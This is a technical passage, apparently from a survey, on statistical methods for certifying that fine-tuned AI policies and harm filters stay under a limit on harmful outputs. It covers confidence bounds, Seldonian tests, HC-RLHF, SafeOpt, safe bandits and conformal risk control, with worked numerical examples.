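| Bound | What it needs besides independent responses | Margin | Ceiling | Most harmful responses that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Costs within a known range | 3.9 points | 7.4% | 11 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Costs within a known range | 2.4 points | 5.9% | 27 |
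| Exact binomial | Yes-or-no labels | 1.1 points | 4.6% | 38 |

The three results don't contradict one another, because failing a test means only that the developer couldn't use that bound to establish a rate under 5%. The looser bounds require more responses because they use less of what the developer knows. At the same observed rate of 3.5%, the policy would pass the Bernstein test with about 2,100 responses and the Hoeffding test with about 6,700.

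For a limit on the share of harmful responses, the developer should therefore use the exact binomial bound. It doesn't work for graded scores, which need one of the other two bounds or an approximation based on the normal distribution. Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of the scores. If they run from −20 to +20, 1,000 responses give a margin of 1.5 points. If the cost model's scores have no fixed range, the developer has to clip them first. The developer should also pick the bound before seeing the data, since trying several and keeping the most favourable is another form of selection.

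Even the exact test rejects many good policies. To pass, a policy must give 38 or fewer harmful responses in 1,000. A policy with a true rate of 3.5% does so only about 73% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% about 94% of the time. A developer who wants to pass reliably has to aim training well below the highest rate that can pass.

### Testing 20 checkpoints

These margins are for a single test. Suppose the developer tests 20 checkpoints and releases one that passes. If all 20 are over the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. Results from checkpoints tested on the same prompts aren't independent, so it is safer to add up the checkpoints' chances of wrongly passing. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a published formula on this point. The original formula bounded the chance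 of accepting a bad policy over $k$ repeated tests by $2\delta$, but the correct bound is $k\delta$, capped at 1.

To keep the total failure probability at 5%, each of the 20 tests gets 0.25%. Hoeffding's margin rises to $\sqrt{\ln 400/2000}$, or 5.5 points. This is larger than the limit, so even a checkpoint with no harmful responses would fail. The exact binomial margin for 35 harmful responses rises from 1.1 to 2.0 points, which puts the ceiling at 5.5%. A checkpoint can now pass with at most 31 harmful responses.

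It's more efficient to choose one checkpoint using data separate from the test set, then test only that checkpoint. The failure probability then stays at 5%, and 35 harmful responses are few enough to pass.

### The Seldonian design: train, then test once

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made this separation the basis of a general framework. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. As *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains, the framework starts by stating mathematically what the researcher wants from the algorithm, before stating what the algorithm should want from a solution. The researcher wants an algorithm that rarely returns an unsafe solution:

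$$\Pr\big(g(\text{returned solution})\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $g$ is the true cost minus the limit. The usual design has four steps.

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a candidate on the training part by any method.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's $g$ from the test part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

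The algorithm returns an unsafe candidate only if the true $g$ is above zero and the bound is at or below zero. The bound is then lower than the true $g$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the candidate, so a badly designed training method can waste effort without breaking the guarantee.

UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the researchers' website on the framework, describes a test on the records of 43,303 students. Three standard algorithms predicted university grades from entrance exam scores. Their average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 grade points on a four-point scale, to the disadvantage of women. Two Seldonian algorithms were required to keep the difference within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Both met this requirement and never returned "No Solution Found".

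An algorithm needs the option to return "No Solution Found" because a user can ask for something impossible, or for more certainty than the data can provide. The framework defines this result as safe. But the developer will then probably keep using the previous model, which may itself be over the limit.

If the model fails the test, the developer will also want to try again. If the developer learns only that the model failed, they can reuse the test set by fixing the number of attempts in advance and splitting $\delta$ among them. If the developer reads the harmful responses and trains against them, the test set has become training data and needs replacing.

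A Seldonian algorithm can only accept or reject a model, so it cannot make an existing model safer. Prinster and colleagues call this the main difference from their own method, which can make an unsafe model deployable by rejecting some of its outputs. Their method controls the expected risk, while a Seldonian test gives a more conservative guarantee about the particular policy it approves. They consider neither guarantee strictly better.

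### HC-RLHF step by step

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF but changes the training constraint and adds a final test.

The training constraint is

$$\hat\mu_C+K\hat\sigma_C\le\tau,\qquad K=\rho_1\,q(B)+\rho_2\,q(n_s).$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the average and standard deviation of recent cost scores, $\tau$ is the limit, $B$ is the batch size and $n_s$ is the number of test prompts. The function $q(n)$ is $t/\sqrt n$, where $t$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which is close to the normal distribution for large samples. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ were both 1, the two terms would be ordinary confidence margins for one batch and for the final test.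 The team inflated them because training repeatedly checks its estimate against the same data, which makes a candidate look safer than it is.

They set the factors to $\rho_1=4$ and $\rho_2=2$, which they found to balance safety and helpfulness well. These values give a large margin. With $\delta$ at 10%, 4,000 test prompts and a batch size $B$ of 128 responses (32 on each of four processors), $K$ is about 0.5, so the average score has to stay half a standard deviation below the limit. If $B$ instead means the 32 responses on one processor, the margin is almost one standard deviation.

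Choosing these factors takes as much judgment as choosing the offset in Safe RLHF, but a poor choice does less damage here. Factors that are too small cause more candidates to fail the final test, while overly large ones may make the policy less helpful.

For the final test, the candidate answers 4,000 prompts kept out of training, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes

$$U=\bar C+q(n_s)\,\hat\sigma_C.$$

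HC-RLHF returns the candidate if $U\le\tau$. This margin is only 0.02 standard deviations, a small fraction of the one in training.

The t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for thousands of graded scores. For rare yes-or-no events, the test is slightly too lenient. In the running example, it would set the ceiling at 4.5% and pass a policy with up to 39 harmful responses, so a policy with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass about 6% of the time.

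### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

The team ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, resampling the data to draw 1,000 training samples for each run. With $\tau=0$ and $\delta=10\%$, every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out dataset.

Thirty successes in 30 runs are barely enough to place the failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence, since a true rate of 9.5% would still give a 5% chance of no failures in 30 independent runs. The resampled datasets overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 30 independent runs would provide. Because the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment shows that the inflated training constraint produced candidates under the limit, but not that the test rejects candidates over it.

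A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on average cost. It used Llama 3.2-3B, 72,000 training samples and one run per method at each limit. The entries show whether the average cost on held-out data was within the limit.

| Limit on the average score | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

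We would expect this pattern if one method had a margin and the other didn't, but there were only two failures. If two failures fell at random among the ten runs, both would be Safe RLHF runs 22% of the time. The team notes that a single run isn't enough to determine how often Safe RLHF fails.

The large margin didn't make the policy less helpful in these experiments. On 100 unseen prompts, a GPT-4 judge found HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It found HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. Results with Qwen2.5-3B were similar. A stricter limit alone probably wouldn't improve helpfulness, so the gain may come partly from HC-RLHF's use of its own policy-gradient algorithm.

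### The guarantee covers the cost model's score

The main weakness of HC-RLHF is that $g$ in its theorem is the average score from the learned cost model. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, the candidate can pass the test with any amount of it.

The score is also harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on harm rankings alone, without the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, but still counts responses that score above 0 as harmful. A proof that the average score is below 0 therefore gives little evidence of how many responses a person would object to.

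Training against the cost model but running the final test on human labels fixes both problems. The proof works for any independent, unbiased measurement of harm. With 1,000 human-labelled responses and the exact binomial bound, the guarantee would apply to the violation rate that the 5% limit is meant to restrict. Each candidate tested would need 1,000 labels.

The theorem assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but users may reword their requests to get past the model's safeguards. The team acknowledges this other gap, and human labels wouldn't help with it.

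### POSTPI: guarantees from human preferences

Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, present an algorithm called POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement). It takes a set of human preferences, a starting policy and a failure probability $\delta$. The probability that it returns a policy worse than the starting policy, judged by the true reward behind the preferences, is at most $\delta$. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know or observe the true reward.

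This guarantee is closer to what a developer needs than one about a learned score, but it is relative to the starting policy. If the starting policy gives harmful responses 6% of the time, a policy that is no worse can still exceed a 5% limit. An earlier algorithm, from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), could let the user set an absolute floor on performance because it used recorded rewards. Comparisons show which of two policies is better but not how good either one is, so preference data alone can't establish an absolute level of harm.

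POSTPI's guarantee also concerns reward. To use it for safety, a developer would have to collect preferences about harm. Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and found that the guarantee held reliably there. They didn't test it on language models.

### Margins that shrink as data arrives

So far the developer collects a fixed number of labels and tests once. The developer could instead label in batches and stop as soon as the policy passes, since the margin shrinks as data accumulates. Each look at the data then counts as a separate test, so with four planned looks, each gets a failure probability of 1.25%. The ceiling for 35 harmful responses in 1,000 rises to just above 5.0%, and the policy fails at the first look. If the rate is still 3.5% after 4,000 responses, the ceiling is 4.2% and the policy passes.

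A larger body of research deals with systems that learn while in use and must stay within the limit at every step. Fine-tuning usually doesn't require this, because the public never sees the responses a policy writes during training. It matters when a developer adjusts a live system, for example by changing the score above which a filter blocks a response.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known method. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every possible setting $x$ a predicted cost $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$. The standard deviation is small near settings that the system has already tried. Written for a limit $b$ on cost, SafeOpt's rule is to try a setting only if

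$$\mu_t(x)+\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\le b.$$

The margin is $\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$. Suppose a new filter setting has a predicted violation rate of 3% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With $\beta_t=2$, the upper estimate is 6%, so SafeOpt cannot try the setting. If trials of neighbouring settings reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 points and the prediction stays at 3%, the upper estimate falls to 4% and SafeOpt can try it. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and works outwards. At each step it picks the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

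*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several constraints at once and proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the method tries is safe. The proof depends on choosing $\beta_t$ correctly.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that, as far as they know, every implementation had replaced the proven $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb, typically a constant such as 2, and so lost the guarantee. In numerical experiments, the constant 2 could lead to actual violations.

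Two standard deviations sound cautious, but they cover one setting at one moment. SafeOpt needs a bound that holds for every setting at every step. If 100 settings each had an independent 2.3% chance of exceeding their upper estimate, at least one would do so 90% of the time. (Errors at neighbouring settings are correlated, so the real figure is lower.) One proven choice is

$$\beta_t=\lVert f\rVert_k+R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\right)},$$

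where $R$ measures the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most that the trials so far could have revealed about the cost function $f$. The norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$ measures the size and irregularity of that function. With a norm of 2, noise of 1, an information term of 5 and $\delta$ at 5%, $\beta_t$ is 6.2, about three times the usual constant.

A margin that wide can stop the search from ever leaving its starting point, which is why rules of thumb are popular. Newer bounds are tighter, and Fiedler and colleagues built one into a version of SafeOpt that keeps the guarantee. But it still needs an upper limit on the norm, which practitioners can hardly derive from what they know about a real system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, as long as safety depends on such a limit, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are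 safe in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, bases its safety on a simpler assumption, a cap on how fast the function can change from one setting to the next. Suppose a trial measures a violation rate of 2%, the measurement is off by at most 0.5 points, and the rate changes by at most 1 point per step. Settings two steps away then have a rate of at most 4.5%. In experiments on several classes of functions, LoSBO was safe and performed better than the existing method. A developer still has to know the cap, but it is easier to reason about than the norm.

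### Safe bandits: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and learns from it. Safe bandit algorithms add a limit on cost. They estimate reward optimistically, so that they try promising actions, and cost pessimistically, so that those trials stay within the limit.

Most safe bandit algorithms limit the expected cost of each action. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually occurs, which should stay at or below a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every round. Their model resembles choosing a drug dose for a patient. A larger dose increases the benefit, the side effects and the unpredictability of both. The algorithm picks a dose $a$ that satisfies

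$$g(a)\left[\hat c_t(x)+w_t(x)+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right]\le\tau.$$

Here $g(a)$ is the strength of the dose's effect on a scale from 0 to 1, $\hat c_t(x)$ is the predicted cost at full strength for patient $x$, and $\kappa$ measures the noise. The formula contains two margins. The allowance $w_t(x)$ covers errors in the estimate, has its own failure probability, and shrinks as the algorithm collects data on similar patients. The last term covers variation between individual outcomes and, like the earlier margin for rare cases, never shrinks.

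With a threshold of 0.6, a predicted cost of 0.8, noise of 0.2 and $\delta$ at 5%, the noise margin is 0.49. The algorithm can go up to 34% strength early on, when the estimation margin is 0.5, and up to 45% once that margin has shrunk to 0.05. With perfect knowledge, it could go up to 47%. A limit on expected cost would allow 75%, but if the noise is symmetric, half of the patients at that dose would exceed the threshold.

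Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that the reward lost through learning grows roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of patient features. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero. They measure this loss against an ideal algorithm that knows the true costs but must obey the same constraint, so the loss excludes the reward given up to the permanent noise margin.

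In simulations with 10,000 rounds, their algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds at each of ten thresholds. An algorithm that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, which confirms that the two limits are far apart when outcomes vary a lot. The 0.02% rate also suggests that the margin was bigger than many users would need. The noise term must cover a broad class of distributions, and at $\delta=5\%$ it allows for 2.45 standard deviations. If the noise is normal, 1.645 would be enough, and the larger allowance cuts violations to about 0.7% even before the estimation margin is added. Another experiment used battery data from NASA, but the researchers fitted a linear model to half of the data and treated it as the truth, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

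None of these methods can handle the weights of a language model. SafeOpt searches a discrete set of settings, which becomes too large to search in more than a few dimensions. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) avoids this by assuming linear constraints. It splits $\delta$ evenly across the steps of the search so that every step is safe with high probability, but the number of constraint measurements grows with $d^3$ for $d$ variables. *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to $d^2$. For an add-on with 10 million weights, $d^2$ is 100 trillion, and harm isn't a linear function of the weights. For a filter threshold and two or three other settings, the number of measurements is manageable.

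Larger systems can avoid the problem by keeping a cautious policy as a fallback. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that explores optimistically and switches to a conservative policy when its pessimistic estimate requires it. The fallback must already be safe, as must the model a developer keeps after "No Solution Found".

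## Set the threshold after training with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses held-out data to adjust the system around a finished model, whereas a test on the same kind of data can only accept or reject the model. The developer leaves the weights unchanged and uses a calibration set of labelled responses to set a parameter that trades usefulness for caution, such as the cost model score above which a filter replaces a response with a refusal. In the running example, the method needs a margin of only 0.1 percentage points because its guarantee is weaker than that of a confidence bound.

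### The rule and its 0.1-point margin

Write $\lambda$ for the dial, with larger values meaning more caution, and $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on calibration response $i$. For a harm filter, the loss is 1 if the response is harmful and the filter lets it through, and 0 otherwise. No loss can exceed a known maximum $B$, which is 1 here. The developer picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

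$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 1,000 labelled responses and a limit of 5%, the losses can add up to at most 49, an observed rate of 4.9%.

The policy in the running example wrote 35 harmful responses, which gives 36/1,001, or 3.6%, so the filter can stay off. Suppose a more helpful version of the policy writes 80 harmful responses in 1,000. The developer counts how many of them each threshold would let through:

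| Block scores above | Harmful responses let through | Value of the rule | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80 | 8.1% | No |
| +3 | 61 | 6.2% | No |
| +2 | 49 | 4.995% | Yes |
| +1 | 37 | 3.8% | Yes |
| 0 | 22 | 2.3% | Yes |

The rule selects +2. It also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even if no response is harmful, the left-hand side is $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 labelled responses.

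This margin reduces usefulness only slightly. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a proof that, when the filter is needed and its threshold can be adjusted finely, the expected loss is at least $\alpha-2B/(n+1)$, which is 4.8% here. However, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a construction that improves any valid method of this kind without further assumptions.

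### Why one extra loss is enough

The proof compares the developer's setting with a setting $\lambda^*$ that nobody could choose in practice, because it depends on the loss on the next response a user will receive. The setting $\lambda^*$ is the least cautious one at which the average loss over all $n+1$ responses is at most $\alpha$. It depends on which responses are in the group, but not on their order. If the responses are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any member of the group, so its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is at most $\alpha$.

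The developer doesn't know the next loss and uses the worst possible value, $B$, in its place. The resulting setting $\hat\lambda$ is at least as cautious as $\lambda^*$. If more caution never increases the loss on any response, the loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no higher than at $\lambda^*$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\right]\le\alpha.$$

The guarantee does not depend on how good the cost model is. A cost model that scored responses at random would still give a valid threshold, but the filter would block a large share of harmless responses.

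### The guarantee is an average over calibration sets

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expectation in this guarantee is over both the new response and the calibration data. A developer has only one calibration set, so the threshold it produces may be too loose.

At the threshold where the true rate is exactly 5%, the binomial distribution gives a 48% chance that 49 or fewer harmful responses in the calibration set get past. When that happens, the rule accepts the threshold and usually goes on to a looser one. So a developer who calibrates once has a nearly even chance of exceeding the limit, much like one who sets no margin.

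The overshoot is usually modest. With 1,000 calibration responses, the true rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets, and it falls between 3.9% and 6.2% for about nine sets in ten. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. They are enough for a harm limit only if a rate of 6.2% would be acceptable.

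A guarantee on the average is reasonable for a developer who recalibrates often and wants to limit total harm over many releases, because releases above the target are offset by releases below it. It is too weak for someone who has to show that a particular release is under 5%.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who developed conformal risk control, gives a stronger guarantee. It requires the true risk to be at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set. Its examples include a classifier that gives a doctor a set of possible diagnoses, where a larger set is more cautious, but the same mathematics works for a filter.

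The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at every setting, then picks the least cautious setting where the bound is below the limit both there and at every stricter setting. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no losses. With $\delta$ at 5%, this bound allows up to 38 harmful responses in 1,000, so the developer in the table has to move from +2 to +1.

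Comparing many thresholds doesn't require splitting $\delta$ between them, because the true risk never rises as the filter gets stricter. The procedure can choose too loose a threshold only if the bound fails at the one point where the true risk crosses the limit, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

This shortcut isn't available when the risk can go up and down along the dial, or when there are several dials. For each setting, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the risk is over the limit. Each test produces a p-value, which measures how surprising the calibration data would be if the hypothesis were true. In the running example, if the true rate were 5%, 35 or fewer harmful responses would occur about 1.4% of the time, so this setting passes a single test at the 5% level.

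Testing 20 settings with an even split of $\delta$ lowers the allowance to 31 harmful responses, as it did for 20 checkpoints. Fixed sequence testing avoids the split. The developer tests the settings in an order chosen before looking at the calibration data, typically from most to least cautious, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can be accepted only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test, so every test can use the full 5% and the allowance stays at 38.

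Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on harm and another on refusals of harmless requests. If no setting passes, it returns none, as a Seldonian algorithm does.

| Method | Guarantee | Harmful responses allowed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Expected rate at most 5% | 49 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Rate at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 38 |
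| Learn then Test, 20 settings in a fixed order | Same | 38 |
| Learn then Test, 20 settings with $\delta$ split evenly | Same | 31 |

### Calibrate the margin of an ensemble

The dial can also be $k$, the number of standard deviations added to an ensemble's average score to get a pessimistic estimate. A developer with 1,000 cases whose true cost is known can choose the smallest $k$ at which the true cost exceeds the estimate in at most 49 of them. If all the models share a mistake, the true cost exceeds the estimate in more cases, so the developer has to choose a larger $k$. This works only if the calibration labels don't contain the same mistake.

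The method of Ovalle and colleagues, which reached its 90% target in the reactor test, also calibrates its margin. It needed much less computation than ensemble-based heuristics because it avoided their scaling problems. It works for numerical predictions and classifications, and it doesn't require access to the true constraint function.

### How fine-tuning strains the two assumptions

A filter satisfies the monotone-loss assumption if the developer counts harmful responses per prompt. It may violate the assumption if the developer instead limits the share of harmful responses among those users see. Suppose 50 of 1,000 displayed responses are harmful. If a stricter threshold blocks one harmful response and 39 harmless ones, 49 of the remaining 960 are harmful, and the rate rises from 5.0% to 5.1%.

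Settings that affect training change harm less consistently than a threshold set afterward. Retraining with a higher weight on cost may lower average harm but make some responses more harmful. Checkpoints have no natural order from least to most cautious.

Three papers from 2026 relax this assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* separates the original proof into two steps. Monotone losses make the chosen setting stable when the data changes slightly, and that stability gives the guarantee, so other stable procedures can get a similar one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* finds that the method still works on a finite grid of settings if the calibration set is large enough relative to the grid. Prinster and colleagues search from the safest setting towards the least cautious and stop before the first violation.

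Fine-tuning also breaks exchangeability because it changes the policy's responses. The straightforward remedy is to label new responses from the finished policy and recalibrate on them. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) relaxes the exchangeability assumption by weighting the calibration data, and Prinster and colleagues' method for policies calculates the weights from the policies themselves.

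### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues start with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose true risk is already within the limit, and a new policy $\pi$ that someone has optimised in any way they like. They blend the two by capping how much more likely any response may become:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big).$$

A very small cap $\beta$ gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. Take a prompt with three possible responses and a cap of 5:

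| | Refusal | Ordinary answer | Risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| New policy | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Capped policy | 36% | 55% | 9% |

The cap cuts the probability of the risky answer from 50% to 5%, and rescaling the three probabilities to add up to 100% raises it to 9%. The developer can use the capped policy without retraining. The system draws a response from the new policy, keeps it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi)$, and otherwise draws again. When it draws the risky answer, it keeps it one time in ten. This method takes extra computation for each answer, and the developer needs the probability of each response under both policies.

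A cap on individual responses limits harm more directly than a KL penalty. If no response becomes more than 1.43 times as likely after rescaling, a harm rate of 3.5% can't rise above 5%, and it reaches 5% only if every harmful response reaches the cap. Calibration can justify a much higher cap when the data shows that the new policy mainly makes harmless responses more likely.

To calibrate the cap, the developer labels responses from the safe policy and weights each by how much more likely the capped policy is to write it. The developer then raises $\beta$ step by step for as long as

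$$\frac{w_1L_1+\dots+w_nL_n+w_{\max}B}{w_1+\dots+w_n+w_{\max}}\le\alpha,$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight that the next response could have. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. Suppose the 1,000 weights add up to 1,000 and the largest possible weight is 10. The weighted harm rate must then be about 4.05% or lower, so the margin has grown from 0.1 points to almost a full point. At a largest weight of 53, the allowance for the next response would exceed 5% by itself and no amount of harmless data would be enough. The margin therefore grows as the new policy moves away from responses that people have labelled.

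Raising the cap doesn't change how harmful a given response is, only how often the policy writes it, so the monotone argument fails and the guarantee has an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon.$$

The instability term $\epsilon$ bounds the average relative change in the chosen cap when one response in the data is swapped for another. With a limit of 5% and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, the guarantee is 5.95%. The developer can't determine $\epsilon$ from the calibration set, and even a small $\epsilon$ matters a lot when the limit is low. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation to obtain. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all the past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

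They report three main experiments. The first, on medical question answering, tests their search from the safest setting, without a cap on the policy. A filter removed low-confidence claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise when the filter gets stricter. Averaged over 25 random splits, the share stayed at or below the target at every level tested. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test or a version of conformal risk control that forces the losses to be monotone. Learn then Test was at a disadvantage because it gives the stronger guarantee.

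The other two experiments use the cap. In one, a statistical model chose which data points to learn from in three datasets (robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use), with some points off limits. The method held violations at the target of 20% while the model's prediction error fell. In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. With control, the share of infeasible sequences followed the chosen tolerance and the sequences still improved, whereas without it the share quickly rose above 80%.

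In both experiments, the controlled policy sometimes did better than the uncontrolled one. In some cases the model that had to avoid forbidden data points ended up with a lower prediction error, and the sequences improved slightly more under moderate control. Prinster and colleagues think the uncontrolled policy wasted more of its attempts on infeasible options. But moderate control still allowed more than 60% of sequences to be infeasible, so these results don't show that a policy can meet a 5% limit on harm without losing performance. Avoiding harmful answers also won't raise a chatbot's usefulness score unless that score counts them as failures.

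### The least that a filter has to refuse

A developer can work out before calibrating whether a limit is realistic. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers systems that either answer or abstain, and limits the average loss among the answers given. If the average loss without abstaining is $\mu$, losses are at most 1 and $\mu$ is over the limit, then

$$\Pr(\text{abstain})\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

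Let $p$ be the share of prompts that get an answer. The answers contribute at most $\alpha p$ to $\mu$, and the withheld responses at most $1-p$, so $\mu\le\alpha p+1-p$. Rearranging gives the floor.

For the policy with 80 harmful responses in 1,000, the floor is 0.03/0.95, or 3.2%. A perfect filter would block 32 responses, all harmful, and leave 48 harmful ones among the remaining 968. Real filters have to block more because their scores also flag harmless responses. If only one blocked response in five is harmful, the filter has to block 200 of the 1,000 to bring the harmful share of the rest down to 5%, and 160 of those blocked are harmless. A better cost model or a safer policy would reduce the number blocked, but a tighter statistical bound can't reduce it below the floor.

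Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were extracting names and structured data, answering factual questions and classifying, and the loss measured errors, not harm. At a failure probability of 10%, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, the empirical Bernstein bound 72, and a method based on sequential betting 80, or 11% of the total. The methods certified so few mainly because the models' error rates were far above the targets. On one set of factual questions the average error was 80%, and meeting a 10% target would have required abstaining on at least 78% of the questions.

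The ranking of the bounds depends on the target. When Kotte relaxed the target to 30%, the Hoeffding bound certified 42 of 179 combinations, the betting method 41 and the Bernstein bound 35. Bernstein's formula includes a fixed allowance for small samples. When the losses vary a lot, this allowance outweighs the bound's advantage.

Certified combinations rarely failed on test data from the same source. Over five random splits, the three bounds certified 261, 361 and 409 cases, and each bound had one violation. These violation rates are far below the accepted 10%, which suggests that the bounds left more margin than necessary.

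### Certified thresholds on changed data

However, when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and used the threshold on another, for example moving from newspaper text to social media, the error among the answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were severe changes, since the new dataset's average error was at least 40% in every case. To meet the target, the systems would have had to abstain on at least a third of inputs, but the threshold was set on the old dataset and could not account for this.

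Adjusting the threshold after each observed result also failed in 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes tested. It did better when the data drifted gradually, where violations fell from 15 of 25 cases to one. (As Kotte writes the update, the threshold drops after errors, which would let more answers through, so the adaptive results need some caution.)

A monitor that abstained whenever it couldn't certify the current risk had no violations in the same 16 transfers. Where the target was achievable, it answered 65% to 97% of inputs. However, the monitor needs the true loss on every input, including those where it abstained. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it answers at all and gets feedback only on the answers it gives. For a harm filter, people therefore have to label blocked responses as well as displayed ones.

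### Conformal Arbitrage: switch between two models

Instead of refusing, a system can defer to a more careful guardian, which can be another model or a human expert. Overman and Bayati use conformal risk control to set the threshold $\lambda$ for when a helpful primary model should do this. The primary model scores the available responses. If the top-scoring response leads by more than $\lambda$, the system uses it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the responses within $\lambda$ of the top score. The method needs only the models' scores, so it also works with commercial models whose weights are private.

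Overman and Bayati tested this on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two responses per prompt and human ratings of harm from 0 to 3. They kept only the prompts where the more helpful response was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the guardian always chose the response with the lower harm rating. The limit applied to excess severity, which is the chosen response's harm rating minus the safer response's. Each of 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for evaluation.

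| | Chose the more helpful response | Average excess severity | Used the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model only | 52% | 0.68 | 0% |
| Limit of 0.40 | 39% | 0.38 | 52% |
| Limit of 0.20 | 27% | 0.16 | 82% |
| Limit of 0.10 | 21% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Guardian only | 16% | 0.00 | 100% |

Average severity was within the limit at every level, and the calibrated switch chose the helpful response more often than random switching between the two models. But severity varied between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.064 at a limit of 0.40. If the results were roughly normal, more than a third of the trials exceeded that limit. Some of this variation comes from the evaluation samples, but variation is also expected when a guarantee holds only on average.

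The guardian had access to the human harm ratings, which no deployed guardian would have. The system also chose between two existing responses, and Overman and Bayati note that free-text generation would need a loss designed for that task.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

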